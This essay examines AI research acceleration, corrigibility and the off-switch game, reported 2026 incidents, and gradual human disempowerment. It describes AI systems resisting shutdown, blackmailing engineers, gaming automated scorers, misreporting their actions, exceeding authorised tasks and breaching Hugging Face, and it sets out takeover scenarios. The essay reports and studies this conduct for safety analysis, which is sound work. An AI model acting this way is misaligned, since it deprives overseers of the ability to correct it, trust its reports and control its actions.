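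METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this "50% time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March reduced the recent values by up to 20%.

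By May the measure had reached its limit. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate depends on seeing where a model starts to fail, and a model that completes nearly every task produces too few failures to show this. A long horizon also does not mean that a model is dependable, since by definition it fails half the tasks of that length.

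Anthropic tracks AI's part in research more directly, by rating how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" with only high-level human supervision. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a rise in this share from about 1% to 26% in the months up to August 2026. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster.

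Counting code can mislead for a similar reason. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day grew roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that research did not speed up nearly as much. If half the time on a project goes to work other than coding, even instant coding would at most double the project's speed.

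In August, Anthropic still believed that its models had not doubled the pace of research. It then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 employees. METR estimated, in findings quoted by thezvi, that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The result surprised some close observers, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

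METR's main public evidence for an acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The data included three internal models better than any the public had seen, which matters because Todd had earlier warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be a single jump caused by an unusually large increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted.

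The estimate is still uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check how it reached that number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster.

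Staff reports support the same conclusion but deserve less weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People can badly misjudge such gains. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

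Anthropic has since changed its position. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets a threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

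Evidence from other companies is thinner. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but this measures the company's use of AI, not how much faster it made discoveries. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, says that OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement.

### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

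A doubled pace does not prove that AI research has become self-sustaining. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved while the company was also adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the company stopped adding them. Both could be right, since AI may have doubled the pace but be unable to double it again without more staff and chips.

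If algorithms used to triple in efficiency every year, doubling the pace of progress would make them nine times as efficient each year. In the simple model with *r* = 1, sustaining that pace would require research effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. The speed-up from a single boost by AI would therefore wear off, and only an AI contribution that kept growing quickly could maintain it.

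The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that this will happen. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the comparison of 9% with 15% implies a gap of less than twofold. Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's findings, published six weeks later, make that hard to defend, at least for Anthropic. His point that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the old pace is stronger, because it would explain how AI could do more and more of the research without causing an explosion.

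Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports the further objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this objection, since a company can also spend money on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. If the acceleration depends on such spending, it could end when investors stop paying.

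METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data cannot show whether the acceleration is temporary or will compound. A further doubling of pace, without a matching increase in spending, would be much stronger evidence for Cotra's extrapolation.

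In September, before METR published, 22 authors warned that people were not ready for either possibility. Olson (2026) reported on their paper for Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations are harder to check now that METR's tasks are too easy for the best models.

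### How much time would people have?

People could fail to keep up long before any mathematical explosion. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. The explosive case takes only 29 months, and the slowing case produces a 32-fold improvement in less than twice as long as the Act took. Slow experiments, a shortage of chips or a decision by companies to pause training would give people more time.

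GovAI points out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI research, while automation could add the equivalent of millions more. People could use some of that labour for safety research and checking the other machines' work, but they would still have to decide which results to trust. 80,000 Hours notes that each faster cycle leaves less time to test a model before it helps build the next one. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one of the three internal models in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. By the time METR completed its 11-week review, Anthropic had two more models to assess.

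## Would a strong AGI resist correction, and can it be built to accept it?

Fast progress would be much less dangerous if people could always switch off a machine that went wrong, because they could then fix their mistakes and try again. AI researchers call a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off *corrigibility*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that in 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked for a machine that would let people switch it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair safety measures that broke, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it developed.

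People can also control a machine by aligning it, so that it pursues what they want and they rarely need to stop it. A corrigible machine lets them stop it even when it is pursuing something else, which gives them a second chance if alignment fails. Many researchers doubt that a strong AGI would have either property by default.

### The argument for a sudden takeover

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to reach the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The researchers could not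 have told from its training scores that it had learned the wrong goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would share some subgoals. A machine for proving theorems and a machine for selling shoes would both do better if they kept running, kept their present goals and acquired more money and computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, now called instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues to achieve another goal. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind.

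A capable machine with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and a reason to hide its intention to do so. If it resisted while it was weak, its developers would retrain it, so it would do better to behave well until it could win. Bostrom later called this a "treacherous turn". The takeover in this argument is sudden because people would see good test results until the machine turned against them.

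The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, expects that the machine would win a conflict with humans. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that in one year AI went from never winning a match of Go against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best, and that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The speed comparison means less than it seems to, because a model needs an enormous number of switching operations to produce one word. The Go example is better evidence, although wars and coups have no fixed rules and a machine could not practise them millions of times.

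MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". This is a much stronger claim than that a takeover might happen. Suppose the argument has four steps: the machine acquires the wrong goals, those goals favour seizing power, it resists correction, and it wins. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all four were true would be 66%. At 70% a step, it would be 24%. However, companies will build many machines, and all four steps need to be true of only one of them for a takeover to happen.

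Nobody has a reliable way to estimate these chances. MIRI quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and as saying on another occasion that he thought the existential threat was above 50%. The 20-year limit on the first figure explains some of the difference, but probably not all.

### Is a drive to survive a design choice?

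Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for many years, has long rejected the idea that intelligent machines would naturally want to survive or dominate. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. Animals want to survive because evolution removed those that did not. Machines did not evolve this way, so on this view they would resist shutdown only if their designers gave them a reason to.

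*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) answers this objection with a remark by its co-author Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The paper stresses that a robot needs no built-in instinct to avoid shutdown. Even a robot completely indifferent to its own existence might avoid it, because shutdown would prevent it from delivering the coffee.

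The reply is correct, but the reason it identifies for resisting shutdown can be very weak. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch would raise its expected score from 0.999 to 1. But if doing so also reduced the score by more than 0.001, perhaps because the coffee went cold, the robot would leave the switch alone. A machine told to maximise a company's profits for ever would have much more to lose from being switched off. LeCun is right that designers have a choice, since they can give machines small tasks with definite endings. But leaving out a survival drive isn't enough if companies then give their machines large, open-ended goals.

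The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that the takeover argument depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence and that the leading defences of instrumental convergence establish only weaker ones. He gives most attention to Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who showed mathematically that in certain simple decision problems, most possible goals favour actions that keep more options open, such as avoiding shutdown. But developers do not choose goals at random, and keeping options open falls far short of overthrowing a government.

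It can also be unclear which option gives more power. Whether a general with soldiers is more powerful than a billionaire with money depends on what one wants to do. For this reason, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because someone who controls nearly everything can achieve nearly any goal. This is a problem for people who hope to learn from weaker systems, since the theory would become most accurate when a mistake would do the most harm.

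*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as holding only for some combinations of ability, goals and circumstances. It argues that the philosophical criticisms do not eliminate the safety concern, but they do mean that researchers need evidence about how particular systems behave and can't rely on a theorem about agents in general.

Language models could also pick up a survival drive from their training data, because people wrote the data and most people want to live. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers deliberately trained such a drive into models, using short exchanges in which the assistant treated its continued operation as worth preserving, for example because shutdown would lose unfinished work. They tested the models in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats,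 and an AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. Models trained on fully rewritten answers defended their survival most strongly. One conversation that scored 8 contained clear pleading but no refusal or deception.

This partly supports LeCun's view, because it shows that training can determine whether a model argues for its survival. But a company that trains a model on most of the internet has not chosen every attitude in that data.

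### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a machine would leave its off switch alone without being forced to. In their game, a robot can bypass its human overseer by acting at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the overseer to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot aims to produce as much value as possible for the overseer, but it isn't sure what she values.

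Here is an example with invented numbers. A machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to its overseer and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting alone has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine waits for an overseer who never errs, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine does best by deferring to her, even though nobody has told it to be obedient.

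Now suppose that the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This is better than switching off if *e* is below about 43%. With an even worse overseer, the machine would switch itself off, which is at least a safe failure.

The result changes when the machine is more confident. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Acting alone is better once *e* exceeds about 9.5%, so deferring to an overseer who is right nine times out of ten is now the worse choice.

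| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring stops being best when *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 42.9% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2.0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the overseer's decision reveals which it is. A machine that was completely certain would learn nothing from her decision and would defer only if she never made mistakes.

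A machine should sometimes override its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model, the overseer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. But this would not necessarily keep a confident machine obedient. If the machine were 95% confident that its action was good, an overseer who let through only 2% of bad actions but stopped 12% of good ones would make deferring worth 8.34, slightly less than acting alone. The more confident the machine is, the more it expects to lose by deferring to a cautious overseer who stops many good actions.

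*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error. It finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics, and calls the original paper's assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic.

The more serious difficulty is that a machine would have less reason to defer as it gathered evidence about what people want and its confidence rose, perhaps from 60% to 95% and then 99%. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. A superintelligence would probably expect human overseers to be wrong in more than 2% of difficult cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their model, in which the overseer's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and decide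 for itself.

The danger is a machine that is 99% sure and wrong, even if one that is rightly 99% sure ought to act. Ryan Carey made this criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which showed that an error in how programmers represent human values can remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers an overseer who can't see everything the machine sees. Even if she is perfectly rational, she can make the wrong decision when she lacks the relevant facts.

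Designers could keep a machine more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but it would then produce less value. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from. A machine that constantly asks for permission is safer but less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to build machines that ask less often.

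The game also assumes that the machine already aims to do what is best for the overseer. The CoinRun program's goal was to reach the right-hand end of the level, and an overseer's opinion had no bearing on that goal. The off-switch game therefore explains how a mostly aligned machine could tolerate correction, but not how to correct a machine whose aims have nothing to do with people. Russell still favours the approach. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, he recommended AI that is never completely certain of its goal and called a universal off switch for AI agents technically difficult but essential.

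### Other designs for a machine that accepts correction

Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its goals so that it would expect to do equally well whether or not anyone pressed its off switch. Such a machine would not try to take control of the switch, but it would not repair a broken one either, because it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

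The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proposes building machines that have no preference between outcomes in which they shut down at different times. Such a machine might prefer a good day's work to a bad one, but it would never give up anything to get a second day. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on encouraging people to press the button, because a machine about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage them.

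Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, also philosophers, suggest giving a machine only one final goal, to shut down. People could offer to switch it off once it had finished a task. The danger is that it would find a quicker way to make them switch it off, such as threatening them. It would at least have no reason to hide its intentions for years and then seize power.

All these proposals describe the goals a machine should have, but developers would still have to instil them, and present training does not do so reliably. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues found that models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher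 at Anthropic, wrote this year that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

### Is full control impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the survey of safeguards with Sotala, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that no design can give people full control. He observes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they spend years on it, and says that nobody had offered even a rigorous argument that people could control a superintelligence. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects that people will eventually have to deal with it and may get only one chance.

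Yampolskiy supports his case with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to a gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from exercise. With each step, the car becomes less likely to carry out a foolish order, but the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both complete control and complete safety.

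This is a trade-off, but some compromises are quite acceptable. Most passengers would be happy with a car that stopped at the first safe place, and would not feel that they had lost control of their journey. By the wider definition, they would still have control, because they would be setting a goal and reliably achieving it.

He also argues that people could not verify that a superintelligence was safe. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as print a given symbol. But engineers can restrict themselves to programs they are able to check, and Yampolskiy accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable because people can verify its code. Today's large models are too complex for that, and nobody knows whether a program powerful enough to count as strong AGI could be simple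 enough to check.

Yampolskiy himself quotes a good reply to the claim that safe AI is impossible, from Yudkowsky, who is otherwise among the most pessimistic writers on AI. The claim covers every approach that anyone will ever think of, so one success would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. That may be no more comforting in practice, but it makes extra time much more valuable.

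*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closer to showing how to build an agent that accepts correction. Nayebi gives an agent a small set of safety goals, rather than trying to encode all of human morality, and proves that it would be corrigible in a version of the off-switch game with hidden information. If the agent learns these goals with a small error and plans almost perfectly, the chance that it violates one of them stays within a limit. The result also covers agents that create other agents. Because the proof is about a mathematical model, a developer would still have to show that training had produced an agent with those goals. In CoinRun, training failed to produce the intended goal.

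Making control less likely to fail is worthwhile even if some risk remains. If control had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63%. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, it would be about 1%. Yampolskiy would object that a small chance of failure is still not good enough, because for risks to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". He has a point about control that has to last indefinitely, since even the smaller risk would reach nearly 10% in a thousand years.

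### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

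Many of the agents had exercises that were accidentally impossible to solve. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them, rather than to steal answers. Some had other reasons, such as obtaining shared infrastructure and credentials, according to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). He adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

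These findings about motive are the best available, but they have weaknesses. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to one week of a two-month episode and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. They could not read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the episode. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

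The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident the same month, when it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

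AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Most of the actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents trying to complete the exercise. Some had instructions that wrongly implied there was no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

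In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. It was also better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This resembles the trade-off in the off-switch game, where a machine that defers more achieves less.

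The decision shows that a company can notice such a problem and hold back a product, but not that it can fix the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model for later versions and train it with rewards for the correct behaviour. Developers also used rewards to train the agents that tried to fool their scorer.

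The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank quoted by Hindustan Times, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The figure depends on what people report, and the Hugging Face breach probably made them more alert to such incidents.

### Do AI systems have a survival instinct?

At a summit in India in November 2026, Russell said that AI systems have a "very strong self-preservation instinct". Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* gives his reasons. Developers train AI to imitate people, who want to stay alive, so he expects the machines to acquire the same desire. He also cited experiments in which a system that faced shutdown blackmailed the engineer responsible. He told NDTV that the systems believe their own existence matters more than that of human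 beings.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models simple problems to solve and then told them that a shutdown was coming. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. In a separate test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in about 84% of cases. Palisade later tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) puts the highest resistance rate at 97%, under explicit instructions not to interfere.

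But the models in Palisade's tests had unfinished work, so they could have resisted shutdown just to finish it, as the coffee robot would. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* argues more generally that choosing to stay on in a test does not demonstrate a motive to survive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI to earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which scientists often read too much into the apes' behaviour.

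One result does favour Russell. CNews' *Исследователи обеспокоены появлением у ИИ инстинкта самосохранения* (2025) reports that models resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again. Temporary and permanent shutdowns both interrupt the task, so concern for the task alone would not explain the difference. Palisade also considered whether unclear instructions caused the resistance. Clearer wording reduced Grok 4's resistance from about 93% to 72%, but the rate rose to 97% when Palisade put the same instruction where models normally give it more weight. Unclear instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a model may also be acting out a familiar story about a machine that fears death.

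The incidents of 2026 fit Russell's claim less well. In the July breach, some agents risked failing their own exercises by taking part in experiments so that the group could learn something. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that several volunteers ended their runs early. An agent with a strong instinct to preserve itself should have refused. If the agents didn't treat the end of a run as death because other copies continue, or if they were protecting the group, then their instinct was not the human one that imitation is supposed to explain. AISI's incident and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra involved excessive persistence at a task, and neither account mentions fear of shutdown.

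Russell told the same summit that the agents attacked another company because OpenAI had asked them to do well on an exam. This explanation of the breach does not require an instinct either, and it fits instrumental convergence as his 2016 paper described it. On the evidence so far, persistence at tasks explains the incidents, while something like a learned preference for survival may explain part of the laboratory results.

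A better test would separate the two. *Existential Indifference* describes an experiment by Migliarini and colleagues (2026) in which a model decides whether new software should replace old software. In one version the model plays the old software, and in the other it plays the replacement. The task is otherwise the same, so a model that exaggerates the costs of switching only when it would be replaced is showing a bias towards itself.

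If resistance to correction were an instinct copied from people, engineers could try to remove it with better training data. But if it comes from persistence, any hard task can produce it, and companies are deliberately making their agents more persistent.

Either cause could lead to a takeover. The July breach felt to Cotra more than halfway to one, and she thinks the best agents could probably run a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. She fears they might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect the operation, until they controlled the company. She acknowledges that the July agents made little effort to hide from people. They were concentrating on the automated scorer, but she thinks they could easily have focused on human investigators instead.

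## Could people lose control without any AI seizing it?

Cotra's scenario depends on AI agents that scheme against the people who run them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any scheming. Companies, governments and private individuals would hand tasks to AI one after another because it did them better or more cheaply. Even if each handover were sensible and each system did what its owner asked, people as a whole could end up with little influence over their future.

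### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures provide much of what people want. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people's work, taxes and attention, so they damage themselves if they neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

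In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies therefore make what workers want to buy. If workers' share shrank, as it does in Restrepo's model, companies would have more reason to build data centres and less reason to build houses.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing recruits had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In February 1917 troops in Petrograd joined the protesters the tsar had ordered them to suppress, and he abdicated within days.

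Culture has depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined everyone who believed it would run out of people to pass it on. It could last much longer if AI systems spread it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a cultural pattern can pass from one AI to another. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could spread without them.

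Changes in one area can speed up changes in the others. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the resulting laws and attitudes would help the companies grow further. Attempts to fix one area can also weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, this would ease poverty, but people who once supported the government with their taxes would depend on it for food and rent.

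People might stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

In an invented example, a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from ordinary people and 20 from AI companies. Some decades later it still collects 100, but only 10 come from ordinary people. A programme of better schooling would cost 5 units and raise what ordinary people pay by a tenth.

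| | People pay 80 | People pay 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost if people withhold half their taxes | 40 | 5 |
| Extra revenue from better schooling | 8 | 1 |
| Gain or loss after paying for the schooling | +3 | −4 |

At first, even a selfish government would pay for the schooling and try to avoid a tax revolt, but later it would need some other reason to do either. Drago and Laine make the same point about money when they compare this state with oil states. This state has also replaced most of its police with machines, so when it gives an unpopular order, it has to worry about what a few technicians will do, rather than thousands of armed men as in 1917.

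Chin and colleagues name four things that anyone in control needs: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit the main goal. The citizens of this state have trouble with all four.

People can still vote for any goal, but they can no longer achieve some of them. For example, they might be unable to raise taxes on AI companies if the companies could move abroad and take 90% of the state's revenue with them.

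The citizens' loop of sensing, deciding and acting is also too slow. They learn what the government is doing from news that AI selects and summarises, and they can act on it at an election every four years, while AI systems may revise regulations every day. Chin and colleagues similarly note that a thermostat measuring the temperature once a year could not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heating.

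The loss of capacity is probably the most serious. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies used to make governments give way, but they would no longer have much force. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do. Parliament might always have the legal power to switch off the policing machines but never use it because too few officers remain to take over.

Finally, the parts of the state pursue goals that the citizens did not choose. The finance ministry tries to keep AI companies profitable, and the policing system tries to prevent unrest. Both do their jobs well. Voting normally corrects this, because a government that strays too far from what voters want loses office. But voting only works if the losers leave, and they leave partly because they would risk strikes and mutiny if they stayed.

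So far, only the citizens have lost control. The ministers may have more control than ever, so this is a concentration of power in human hands. For people in general to lose control, the ministers would have to lose it too. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A minister who always signs what the system recommends still has the formal authority to decide but has little influence on the decision.

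*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Ministers who could still reject AI advice and hire human officials would not count as permanently disempowered. But they would need a reason to reject the advice and enough understanding to judge the alternatives.

### Competition between firms and between states

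Competition gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose staff check an AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, the company drops the checks to save money. Later it gives the AI vaguer tasks, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that refuse to do the same lose business.

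Delegation to AI can transform an economy even if no firm changes its policy. Suppose half of an industry belongs to firms that delegate freely and grow by 10% a year, and the other half to cautious firms that grow by 5%. After 20 years, the firms that delegate will have about 72% of the industry. In practice, cautious firms would probably copy their rivals, which would make the change faster.

States face similar pressure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence. An army that waited for human approval could also lose to one that acted without it.

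The handover can begin while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. For example, a newspaper whose editors approve AI-written articles might outsell one whose journalists write everything, even if the editors would never have chosen those stories themselves.

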